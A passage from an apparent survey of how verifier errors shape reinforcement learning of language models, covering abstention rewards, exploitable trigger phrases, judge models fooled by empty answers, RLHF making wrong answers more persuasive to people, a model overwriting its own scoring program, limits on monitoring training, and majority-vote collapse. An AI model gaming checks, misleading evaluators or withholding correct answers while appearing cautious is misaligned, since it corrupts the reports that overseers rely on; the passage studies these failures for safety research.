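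GRPO removes this incentive between prompts. Developers choose the prompts, and GRPO compares each rollout only with other answers to the same prompt, so the policy gains nothing from easy prompts. The incentive remains within an answer when the prompt lets the policy choose what to claim, as in a request to explain an experimental result or to prove something new about an object. If half of a group makes the hard claim and half the easy one, the mean reward is about 0.57. The hard claims score 0.32 below the mean on average, and the easy ones 0.32 above it. Training therefore makes the hard claim rarer, even though it is right half the time.

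Long answers create the same problem when the reward is the share of their claims that pass a check. For an answer with nine easy claims and one hard one, a perfect verifier would give an average reward of 0.86, or 0.90 if the policy left out the hard claim. With the false-negative rates above, correct claims earn 0.83 with the hard claim and 0.89 without it. Rewarding the number of passing claims instead would favour keeping the hard claim, but it would also reward padding.

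There is little direct evidence that policies learn to make this substitution. The best example comes from a benchmark, described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, in which a model must work out a general rule from labelled examples. The checker tests only whether the model's labels are right, so a list of correct labels passes without a rule. Models trained with RLVR produced such lists instead of rules, in one model's case on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Because the checker accepted these lists as full solutions, they are false positives as well as substitutions. A checker that required a rule would remove the incentive to list labels.

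### Guessing, abstaining and stating confidence

A right-or-wrong reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer. Training with this reward therefore discourages honest abstention, because any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward.

A penalty for errors changes the incentive. Give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold that the developer chooses. A policy whose answer is right with probability p then expects

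p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected reward for answering is positive when p is above the threshold t and negative when p is below it. The table shows this reward at three levels of confidence.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Right 20% of the time | Right 50% | Right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | −1 | 0.6 |
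| 0.9 | 9 | −7 | −4 | 0 |

The rule works as intended only if the verifier is accurate. Training rewards the policy when the verifier accepts its answer, so the policy's best choice depends on the probability of acceptance. If the verifier rejects 49% of correct answers to the hardest problems, even a policy that always solves them has only 51% of its answers accepted. At t = 0.75, it would earn more reward by abstaining on all of these problems, so it would withhold correct answers while appearing cautious to an outside observer.

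GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a small penalty for errors can have as much effect as a large one. If one rollout in a group of 16 abstains and the other 15 are wrong, the abstention gets an advantage of about 3.87 whether the penalty is 0.01 or 9. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, 15 attempts will all fail about 46% of the time. A tiny penalty can therefore push the policy strongly toward abstaining on problems it would otherwise have learned to solve. Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, produces advantages that still depend on the size of the penalty.

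Another approach asks for a stated confidence instead of a choice between answering and abstaining. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, describe a reward that Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025. The policy gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, an example of a proper scoring rule, which means that the policy does best by stating its true probability of being right. If that probability is p, honest confidence earns p² on average. An answer that is right 20% of the time earns 0.04 with an honest confidence of 20% and −0.6 with a confidence of 100%. The policy should still give its best guess, but with a warning attached.

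Because p² rises with p, the reward favours the answer most likely to be correct, which is desirable for a question with a fixed answer. But if the policy can choose what to claim, the reward favours easy claims more strongly than a reward of p would. Even with a perfect verifier, a hard claim with p = 0.5 earns 0.25 and an easy one with p = 0.9 earns 0.81, a ratio of 3.2 instead of 1.8. A verifier that rejects 49% of correct answers would also teach a policy that is always right to state a confidence of 51%, so the policy's stated uncertainty would reflect the verifier's error rate.

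Puri and colleagues compared the calibration reward with an ordinary correctness reward by training the same 8-billion-parameter model on each. With the calibration reward, accuracy with one answer was higher on medical diagnosis (55% versus 50%) but slightly lower on questions with missing information (17% versus 19%) and short programs (27% versus 29%). None of their measures counts abstentions, so the comparison does not show whether either reward made the model more likely to leave a question unanswered.

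### Important work that resists checking

GRPO does not reward a policy for favouring easy prompts, but developers have a reason to choose prompts that are easy to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a wide and growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their essay presents a view of AI's effects on society and announces a new research organisation, but does not measure what training does to a model.

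*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises an *MIT Technology Review* account of recent tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. For leading models, this length has kept growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

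*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures a similar kind of judgement. A model sees 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. There is no other standard of correctness, so the benchmark relies on agreement between researchers, who discussed their disagreements before revising their scores. It includes only judgements that they called strongly confident. Even so, an experienced researcher would match the benchmark's answer an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched it 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

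With 92 pairs, the uncertainty range around 60% is about 50% to 70%, so the model was clearly below the human estimate but barely distinguishable from guessing. It would also be a weak verifier. If its errors are equally common in both directions, 60% agreement corresponds to a J of 0.2, compared with 0.54 for a human researcher.

AI systems have done much better at safety research with measurable goals. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures and outperformed the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

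The contrast shows that models are better at research they can check, but it doesn't show that training with a verifier made them worse at other research. A model may have poor research taste because it has had little training in it. Researchers' preferences are scarce and noisy as training data, and the success of a research direction can take years to confirm. In that case, RLVR hasn't narrowed the model's behaviour, and the model's taste might even be better than it was before RLVR.

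However, training can still damage abilities that the training data doesn't cover. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was trained against a checker with uncorrected errors, and its score on a set of science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9. Testing whether research judgement declines in a similar way would require running a benchmark like *TASTE* on the same model before and after RLVR. The benchmark would need many more than 92 pairs to detect a change of a few percentage points.

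## Wrong answers the verifier accepts with confidence

A wrong answer that the verifier accepts gains as much probability as a correct one, and the training score rises either way.

### Why training selects for the verifier's mistakes

Suppose a developer tests a verifier on 100 answers from an untrained policy. Sixty are correct and pass, and 39 contain ordinary mistakes and fail. The last one is wrong, but the verifier accepts it because of a feature such as its tone or layout. Of the 61 answers that pass, 60 are correct, so the developer can reasonably treat a passing answer as about 98% likely to be correct.

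Training then removes the ordinary mistakes, which get no reward, and reinforces the feature. If wrong answers with the feature become as common as correct ones, the verifier accepts every answer, but only half are correct. The verifier still scores each answer as it did in the test, but the 98% figure no longer holds because it was measured on a mix of answers that the policy no longer produces.

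A feature that makes the verifier confident in wrong answers can spread quickly during training because the same feature often works on every problem. Correct solutions differ from problem to problem, but a single turn of phrase can earn a reward on thousands of prompts, and each reward reinforces it.

Researchers first studied this effect in learned reward models. The standard reference is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) cites it for the finding that the loss of intended reward grows as optimisation gets stronger. Pass-or-fail checks seemed safer than learned reward models. Gupta and Joshi quote one paper that calls exact matching against an answer key unhackable. They also quote an earlier survey, which argues that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

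### Stronger models make errors that are harder to detect

A verifier can also get worse at catching errors even when the answers contain no feature that exploits it. Zhou and colleagues compared how well verifiers without an answer key catch different models' mistakes. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

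Suppose 60% of the policy's answers are correct and the verifier accepts 90% of those. If it rejects 68% of wrong answers, 81% of the answers it accepts are correct. If it rejects only 17% of wrong answers, that figure drops to 62%, barely above the 60% with no verifier. J, the share of the reward signal that remains after the verifier's errors, falls from 0.58 to 0.07.

A stronger model is also right more often, which partly makes up for the weaker screening. When 90% of its answers are correct, so are 91% of those the verifier accepts, which means the verifier barely improves accuracy. In a test on 181 mathematics problems, filtering answers with GPT-4o cut a 27-billion-parameter model's lead over a 9-billion-parameter model from 10.3 points to 2.5, because the filter removed more of the smaller model's errors.

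Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of mistake. Weak models contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. Strong models may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake. The 68% and 17% come from two separate models, so they do not show that one policy's errors become harder to detect as it trains. Gupta and Joshi consider that likely but say it remains a hypothesis for checkers with an answer key.

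### Random errors mostly slow learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens if the verifier's errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether an answer is correct. Correct answers then earn J more than wrong ones on average. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, the gap in average advantage is J/σ. If w is the probability of a wrong answer and η the learning rate, then

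dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J sets the direction of learning. Errors die out if J is positive, take over if it is negative, and show no systematic change if it is zero. As long as J is positive, its size affects only how long learning takes. In the same group's experiments on Python programming, learning changed direction at J = 0.

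False positives and false negatives slow learning by different amounts, because σ depends on the kind of error. At J = 0.3, when 85% of answers are wrong, the formula gives learning about twice as fast if all the verifier's errors are false negatives as it does if all are false positives. At the same J, when only 10% of answers are wrong, false positives slow learning less. This difference may explain a result Gupta and Joshi report from the programming experiments, where most answers were wrong. At J = 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% with mostly false negatives and 14.6% with mostly false positives, compared with 20.8% for an accurate verifier.

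Some models tolerate a lot of random error. In one study from the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a set of 500 mathematics problems after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, even though J was still 0.4. Random errors can also lower final accuracy if training stops early or includes a KL penalty, since the penalised policy settles at a point that depends on J.

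### Errors the policy can produce at will

The formula treats all wrong answers as equally likely to pass. In the opening example, the verifier accepted 1 of 40 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 2.5%. If it also rejected a tenth of the correct answers at random, J would be 0.875, which looks very good. But a correct answer would receive an average reward of 0.9, while the wrong answer with the feature would receive 1, so the policy with the highest reward would always give that wrong answer.

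Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how such errors affect training. They used sums of three to six decimal numbers because a program can check these exactly, so the true accuracy is always known. They then gave the verifier chosen errors, such as accepting any answer that contained a certain word. They trained two base models for up to 500 steps, with new problems at every step. The table shows accuracy on 500 further problems, with one attempt before the slash and 16 attempts after it.

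| Verifier in training | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | OLMo 3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 / 86.2 | 16.2 / 75.8 |
| Accurate | 85.6 / 91.0 | 93.5 / 96.2 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 / 89.2 | 87.4 / 92.8 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 / 87.4 | 54.3 / 70.4 |
| Accepts anything with a certain polite word | 64.3 / 90.0 | 54.3 / 82.6 |
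| Accepts anything naming a programming language | 0.6 / 4.0 | 2.0 / 21.2 |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random did little damage, but rewarding a single exploitable word destroyed nearly all of both models' ability. The two exploitable words had very different effects because they led to different behaviour. Policies rewarded for the polite word put it at the start of an answer and then mostly reasoned correctly. Once every answer contained the word, every rollout earned the same reward, so learning stopped. Policies rewarded for naming a programming language wrote code they could not run and then gave an arbitrary number as the result.

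With the polite word, Qwen3 still solved 90.0% of problems within 16 attempts, about as many as after accurate training, but it did not gain the same reliability. With the programming language, it could solve almost none of the problems it could solve before.

To predict which triggers do harm, Egashira and colleagues measured whether answers containing a phrase were better or worse than average before training, according to the accurate checker. They call this the conditional advantage. They then trained a separate OLMo 3 model for each of about 60 phrases, with a verifier that accepted any answer containing that phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern:

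| Phrase that triggers acceptance | Answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes adding to a running total | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| Describes adding the first numbers | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| Repeats part of the instructions | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| Announces a check | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Rare triggers were harmless only when they came with worse answers. A rare phrase that came with good answers spread along with them, and accuracy levelled off early. The margin for safety is also thin, since the harmless phrase in the last row was only about half as common at the start as the one that ruined the model.

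The verifier's initial error rate is a poor guide to how training turns out. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at first, but the trained policies were worse, probably because the reward pushed their answers consistently too high or too low. The outcome also depends on the policy. An instruction-trained Qwen model never named the programming language during training, so the error that ruined the base models had no effect on it. A trigger that worked only half the time also did little harm.

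The experiment deliberately uses a simple task and artificial errors, but the main pattern also appeared in a model with 32 billion parameters.

### How real verifiers fail

Across the 58 studies in their survey, Gupta and Joshi find that the outcome depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can learn to trigger its errors. Judge models are the most vulnerable. Some approve answers that have no content or contain only a stock opening phrase. In one study, a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters accepted such answers 81% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 15% of the time. Larger judges did not reliably reject more of them.

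A policy that finds a wrong answer the verifier confidently accepts can undergo mode collapse, giving only that useless answer. In one training run, 94% of outputs became the same short phrase. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed on mathematics problems within about 170 steps, mostly onto empty answers.

Verifiers that score individual reasoning steps have a related weakness. Researchers trained a policy against one of these verifiers and then rephrased its answers, which removed 43% of its gain in reward. That share of the gain therefore came from wording. The outcome is worse when a policy can overwrite the program that scores it. One small model learned to do this in 99.9% of its rollouts and solved only 1.2% of its programming problems.

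Unit tests also accept many wrong programs, but a policy cannot always exploit this. In one study, incomplete tests raised the training score by 8.4 points and accuracy on new problems by only 0.2, yet the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps. No general habit exploits errors in the answer key either, but they can still narrow a policy. When researchers replaced correct reference answers with a model's own mistakes, the trained model solved fewer problems than its starting model when given more than one attempt at each. Training a model on its own majority votes can reinforce its mistakes in the same way.

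Only seven of the studies tested a defence against exploitable verifier errors during reinforcement learning. In one, retraining a judge on the phrases that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses seen with the original, but a new search found other phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

### What the training record cannot show

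Moya and colleagues prove that if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness, no amount of monitoring of training can guarantee that a developer will find the wrong answers it accepts.

Two tasks can have the same prompts and the same verifier, even though every accepted answer is correct in one task and some are wrong in the other. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so every reward, probability and gradient is the same in both. A monitor that reads only this record can't tell the tasks apart. No adjustment based only on the record is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers, because the same record also fits a task in which those wrong answers are correct and the correct ones are wrong.

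The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible task, but a monitor can still succeed if it uses outside knowledge, such as the fact that an empty answer cannot be a proof. Uncertainty penalties also rely on the outside assumption that the verifier is more likely to overrate unfamiliar answers.

The paper also derives when accepted errors gain on correct answers. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of those that are wrong. Let s_H, s_G and s_N be the gradients of the log probability of accepted errors, correct answers and rejected answers. The log odds of an accepted error against a correct answer then change at the rate

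p(1 − p) · [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² ]

The first term is positive if changing the parameters to favour correct answers over rejected ones favours accepted errors even more. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so accepted errors tend to spread faster once they are common. In a simulation, accuracy improved throughout when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. It rose and then fell when the initial share was 30%, and fell from the start when it was 50%.

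Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to rewrite strings of digits, with a verifier that checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong earlier, so copying it earned the reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the experimenters audited a quarter of the accepted answers with an accurate check and used the results to train against the errors, 95.2% of answers were correct. They had supplied the misleading hints and first taught the model to copy them, so the collapse is weak evidence of how often this happens. The recovery is more informative because it needed only partial auditing.

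Egashira and colleagues got a similar but weaker benefit from occasional accurate checks. Using the accurate verifier on every tenth step largely restored the runs that had levelled off, but the runs that collapsed needed it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

### When the verifier is a person

People's mistakes can shape a policy too, usually through a reward model trained on their judgements. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to catch. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The 35 evaluators for the reading task had three minutes per answer. The 10 for the programming task had ten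 minutes and could run the program on their own tests.

The table shows how often they approved wrong answers, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
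| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval of all answers rose by 6 to 14 points, while accuracy hardly changed. With the first reward, their verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time after RLHF, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

After RLHF, the model's wrong answers were more persuasive. Before, it sometimes argued for one option and then chose the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote but failed most of the full test set. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training removes only the errors that people notice.

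When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the trained models improved at the tasks and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flawed reward probably caused the misleading answers. The programming result is less surprising given that the experimenters had no large set of human judgements and instead rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, much like those people write. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

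A detector that read a model's internal activations did little better than chance at identifying these flawed programs, although it had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them.

### Training for answers that are easy to check

One remedy is to train the policy to write answers whose errors are easy to detect. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A small verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, then trains in two roles. In the "helpful" role it is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. The next verifier trains on examples from both roles, and the cycle repeats. The verifier therefore keeps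 learning from the prover's current errors, which it could not do if it were only tested on a fixed set of answers.

Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a wrong solution that the verifier accepted. People with 45 seconds per solution also became better at judging the helpful prover's work, although no people took part in the training. By contrast, training that rewarded only correct final answers made the solutions long and eventually almost unreadable, and people judged them less accurately.

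The helpful prover ended well above its starting accuracy but below the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. Training worked when the verifier had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computation. Training became unstable with a much smaller verifier, and a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that people found hard to check.

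Kim and Lee try to avoid the loss of accuracy by training one model only to solve problems and a second, the translator, to rewrite each solution in a form that is easy to check while keeping the answer. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, while their version of the original method reached only 22.3%. The original method may have done badly partly because it gave the model no room to reason before writing the solution. The translator keeps wrong answers too, so its reward falls if it makes one look convincing. The study did not test the solutions on people, so it is unknown whether this works for human readers.

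Both versions need training problems with known answers. They offer a way to make solutions readable on problems where developers can already check the result, in the hope that solutions will also be readable on problems where they cannot.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker such as Lean offers much stronger protection. If it accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its assumptions, however persuasive or obscure the text is. But as Gupta and Joshi point out, the checker cannot check whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant.

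Suppose someone wants a proof that every number of a certain kind has some property, but writes the conditions so that no number meets them all. The statement is then true whatever the property is, and one can prove it briefly by showing that the conditions contradict each other. That proof is valid but has no bearing on the intended problem. Looking for contradictory conditions can work on any statement with this flaw, so a policy trained on many such statements could learn to do it habitually.

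Such flaws are common in collections of problems. An audit of five Lean benchmarks reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. Some statements were empty in this way, which inflates scores, and others could not be proved, which lowers scores. In another system, a model translated answers into formal statements before proving them, and only 84.5% of the answers that passed were correct.

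For a single important theorem, people can check that the formal statement matches the intended one by reading it and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. This makes a formal proof of a well-known conjecture very strong evidence. Training, however, can use many thousands of statements written by a model, and few people will read them all.

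## Models trained on their own confidence

Answer keys, unit tests and proof checkers take work to build, and for many questions none exist. Some developers therefore use the policy as its own verifier. They base the reward on the policy's confidence in an answer, the agreement among its rollouts, or its evaluation of its own output when prompted.

### From answer keys to the model's own vote

Early self-training relied on known answers. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a 6-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning for each training question. They kept only the reasoning that reached the known answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the resulting model scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

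As the cycle repeated, the model eventually stopped solving new problems, because it learned nothing from the ones it failed. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave it the correct answers to those problems as hints, asked for reasoning that led to them, and trained it on that reasoning as if there had been no hints.

Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, also used the failed solutions. They trained a verifier on pairs of right and wrong solutions and used it to choose the best of 64 candidates at test time, which raised accuracy by 4 to 17 percentage points over earlier methods. In both projects the model wrote the solutions, but the researchers used an answer key or unit tests to check which were right.

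Later methods drop the key. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), introduced in 2025, samples N rollouts for a problem and treats their most frequent final answer as correct:

r(y) = 1 if y ends in the most frequent final answer, and 0 otherwise

R-Zero trains its solver in the same way. Other methods use the policy's token probabilities. One such reward, called self-certainty, averages over the T tokens of an answer:

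r(y) = (1/T) Σ KL( U ‖ π(· | prompt and earlier tokens) )

Here U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The reward is zero if the policy assigns every next token the same probability, and it grows as the policy concentrates probability on a few tokens. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a position scores 0.43 if one token has 70% probability and the others have 10% each, and 2.08 if the split is 97% and 1% each. Related methods reward low average entropy or a high probability for the whole answer.

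None of these rewards depends on whether the answer is right. They can work because the answers a model gives more often and more confidently tend to be correct more often. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one majority-vote run, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose all 16 rollouts are wrong, with three giving the same answer and the other 13 each giving a different one. The majority answer is wrong, but 13 of the 16 rewards are right, because those 13 wrong answers get 0, as they should.

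The 92% figure makes the method look safer than it is. In that example, GRPO gives each of the three matching answers an advantage of about 2.08 and each of the others about −0.48. Training therefore reinforces only the wrong answer those three share, even though most of the rewards are right.

### How a majority reinforces itself

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where majority-vote training leads. Let p be the probability of the majority answer. If each round reached the KL-regularised optimum, with the current policy as the reference policy, the new probability p′ would satisfy

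p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor, and the other answers shrink in proportion. The table starts with the majority answer at 40% and uses β = 1, so the odds grow by a factor of 2.72 per round. In the last column, the majority answer is wrong and the correct answer starts second, at 30%.

| Round | Majority answer | Accuracy if the majority is right | Accuracy if the majority is wrong |
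|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 64.4% | 64.4% | 17.8% |
| 2 | 83.1% | 83.1% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 93.1% | 93.1% | 3.5% |

The reward rises identically in both cases, so someone watching only the reward could not tell whether the model was becoming reliable or losing an answer it used to give nearly a third of the time.

He and colleagues prove that the policy converges to its initial majority answer, assuming the majority never changes and every update makes it more probable. The updates also compound only if the reference policy is updated during training. With a fixed reference, the penalty would stop the policy after a single multiplication, although at β = 0.001 that is enough to make the majority answer practically certain.

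Their convergence rate assumes that each round reaches the optimum. Real training takes one partial step per round, so the rate is closer to an upper limit on speed than a prediction. An answer whose probability keeps rising could also level off below 100%. The majority can change early in training when two answers are close. With the 40% and 30% from the table, and all other answers different from one another, the correct answer outnumbers the wrong one in about 29% of groups of 8 rollouts and about 15% of groups of 64. A few such votes could make the correct answer the new majority. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) treats this kind of training as a random process in which one answer locks in.

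At the limit in the theorem, different lines of reasoning that lead to the majority answer keep their relative probabilities. In theory, majority vote therefore narrows the final answers without favouring one method of reaching them. In practice, sampling feedback should still favour common methods, as it does with an answer checker.

Majority vote is worse than a checker when a problem has several correct answers. If the answers with 40% and 30% of the vote were both valid colourings of the same graph, a checker would accept both, but majority vote would give the second a reward of 0, and training would remove it.

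### Gains first, then decline

He and colleagues tested five self-confidence rewards on a base model with 1.7 billion parameters, using about 17,000 competition problems. With majority vote as the reward, accuracy on three mathematics competitions was at first similar to that from training on an answer key, but then fell while the reward kept rising. In one of the runs, Gupta and Joshi report, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps.

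The researchers varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts to test whether poor settings were to blame. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable choices combined, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter model in the overtraining study, which learned from an answer key, kept its single-attempt accuracy for 20 passes over a smaller set. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) likewise finds that a higher sampling temperature changes how fast a policy collapses but not whether it does.

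The rewards failed in different ways. The probability of a whole answer is a product of token probabilities, so it favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003. The policy trained on this reward gave confident answers that were far too short. The two entropy rewards average over tokens, which removes the advantage of short answers but encourages repetition, because a model that repeats itself is nearly certain of each next token. These policies filled their answers with repeated text. Self-certainty and majority vote declined more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.

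How long the gains last depends on the starting model. With majority-vote rewards, the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B failed by steps 40 and 200, respectively. A Qwen model of the same size, already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, still received correct rewards more than 80% of the time at the end of training.

He and colleagues also asked whether the early gains came from corrected mistakes. They trained a separate copy of the 1.7-billion-parameter model on each of 25 problems, with one of the entropy rewards instead of majority vote. In 22 cases the copy only became more certain of the answer it already favoured, right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

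A policy can become much more accurate this way without learning to solve any new problems. In the table above, a model that already favours the right answer goes from 40% to 93% accuracy. Before training, someone who took 16 samples and checked them would already have found that answer 99.97% of the time.

### The same answer to every question

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports the same rise and fall in a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On two sets of training problems, majority-vote training matched the best accuracy of training with an answer key. On the harder set that He and colleagues also used, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the level eventually reached with the answer key, and then collapsed.

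The collapsed model wrote a string of nearly random tokens followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question. This earns the maximum reward because a policy that gives the same answer to every question always matches its own majority vote. It is also an extreme case of answers becoming the same across prompts.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, measured this by counting the distinct final answers in each training batch. The count fell rapidly as accuracy collapsed, until the model gave the same answer throughout a batch and then across batches. In one of their runs, according to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose.

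The number of training problems strongly affects whether a run collapses. He et al. trained on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did.

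The collapse on large sets can't come from each problem slowly settling on its own wrong answer, because the policy saw each of the 16,384 problems only about 1.2 times. In the 32-problem set it saw each problem 600 times, which should have given wrong majorities far more time to take over.

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) proposes that a policy can increase agreement either by settling on a separate answer for each problem or by moving toward one answer for all of them. Settling on separate answers gets slower as the number of problems grows, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. Moving toward one answer shifts parameters that every problem uses in a single shared direction, so its speed does not depend on the number of problems. With enough problems, it is the faster route, and the policy collapses toward one answer. When Ding removed the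 shared direction from the training of a small network, the collapse disappeared, and it returned when the direction was restored. It is harder to establish whether one direction plays the same role in a large language model.

### A judge that learns to accept everything

A model can also grade its own answers explicitly. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Soft-SVeRL* on instructions with several requirements, such as a length limit or a word to avoid. They turned each instruction into a checklist and had the model mark whether its answer met each item. The reward depended mainly on the share of items it marked as met.

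A model trained on its own confidence writes and judges answers with the same parameters, so every training update can change its standards, unlike those of a separate, fixed verifier. Its reward can rise because its answers improve or because its judging becomes more lenient, and the reward alone doesn't show which happened. The model also starts with the same blind spots in judging as in writing, so it is most likely to be overconfident about the answers it tends to write.

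Without safeguards, accuracy on IFEval, a test whose requirements a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse", because the judge approves almost every item of every answer. When they used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge instead, accuracy was almost unchanged, at 73.8% after 200 steps. That run was shorter, but it suggests that accuracy falls because the judge changes during training, and that a model improves little when its judge is no better than it is.

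They then trained the judge on labelled examples and on confident verdicts about recent answers, and penalised approvals of answers that had failed overall. With these safeguards, the model reached 77.0% after 100 steps. With separate judge models of 20 and 120 billion parameters, it reached 84.2% and 85.0%, but after 500 steps. The labelled examples are also an outside check, so the 77.0% does not come from self-judgement alone.

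A model can judge its own work usefully when checking is much easier than solving. In experiments by He and colleagues, models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters judged their own solutions to Countdown puzzles. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the policy began to exploit the judge, but their accuracy then recovered, and true performance kept rising. The smaller base model improved with only one of the two judging prompts. A version trained to follow instructions improved with both, from just over 60% to more than 80%.

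### Losses behind a steady average

A model can get worse at some problems while its average score holds steady. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* by tracking individual problems while three small models trained on their own majority votes. Across all three models, they classified 21.6% of problems as degraded and 0.7% as learned.

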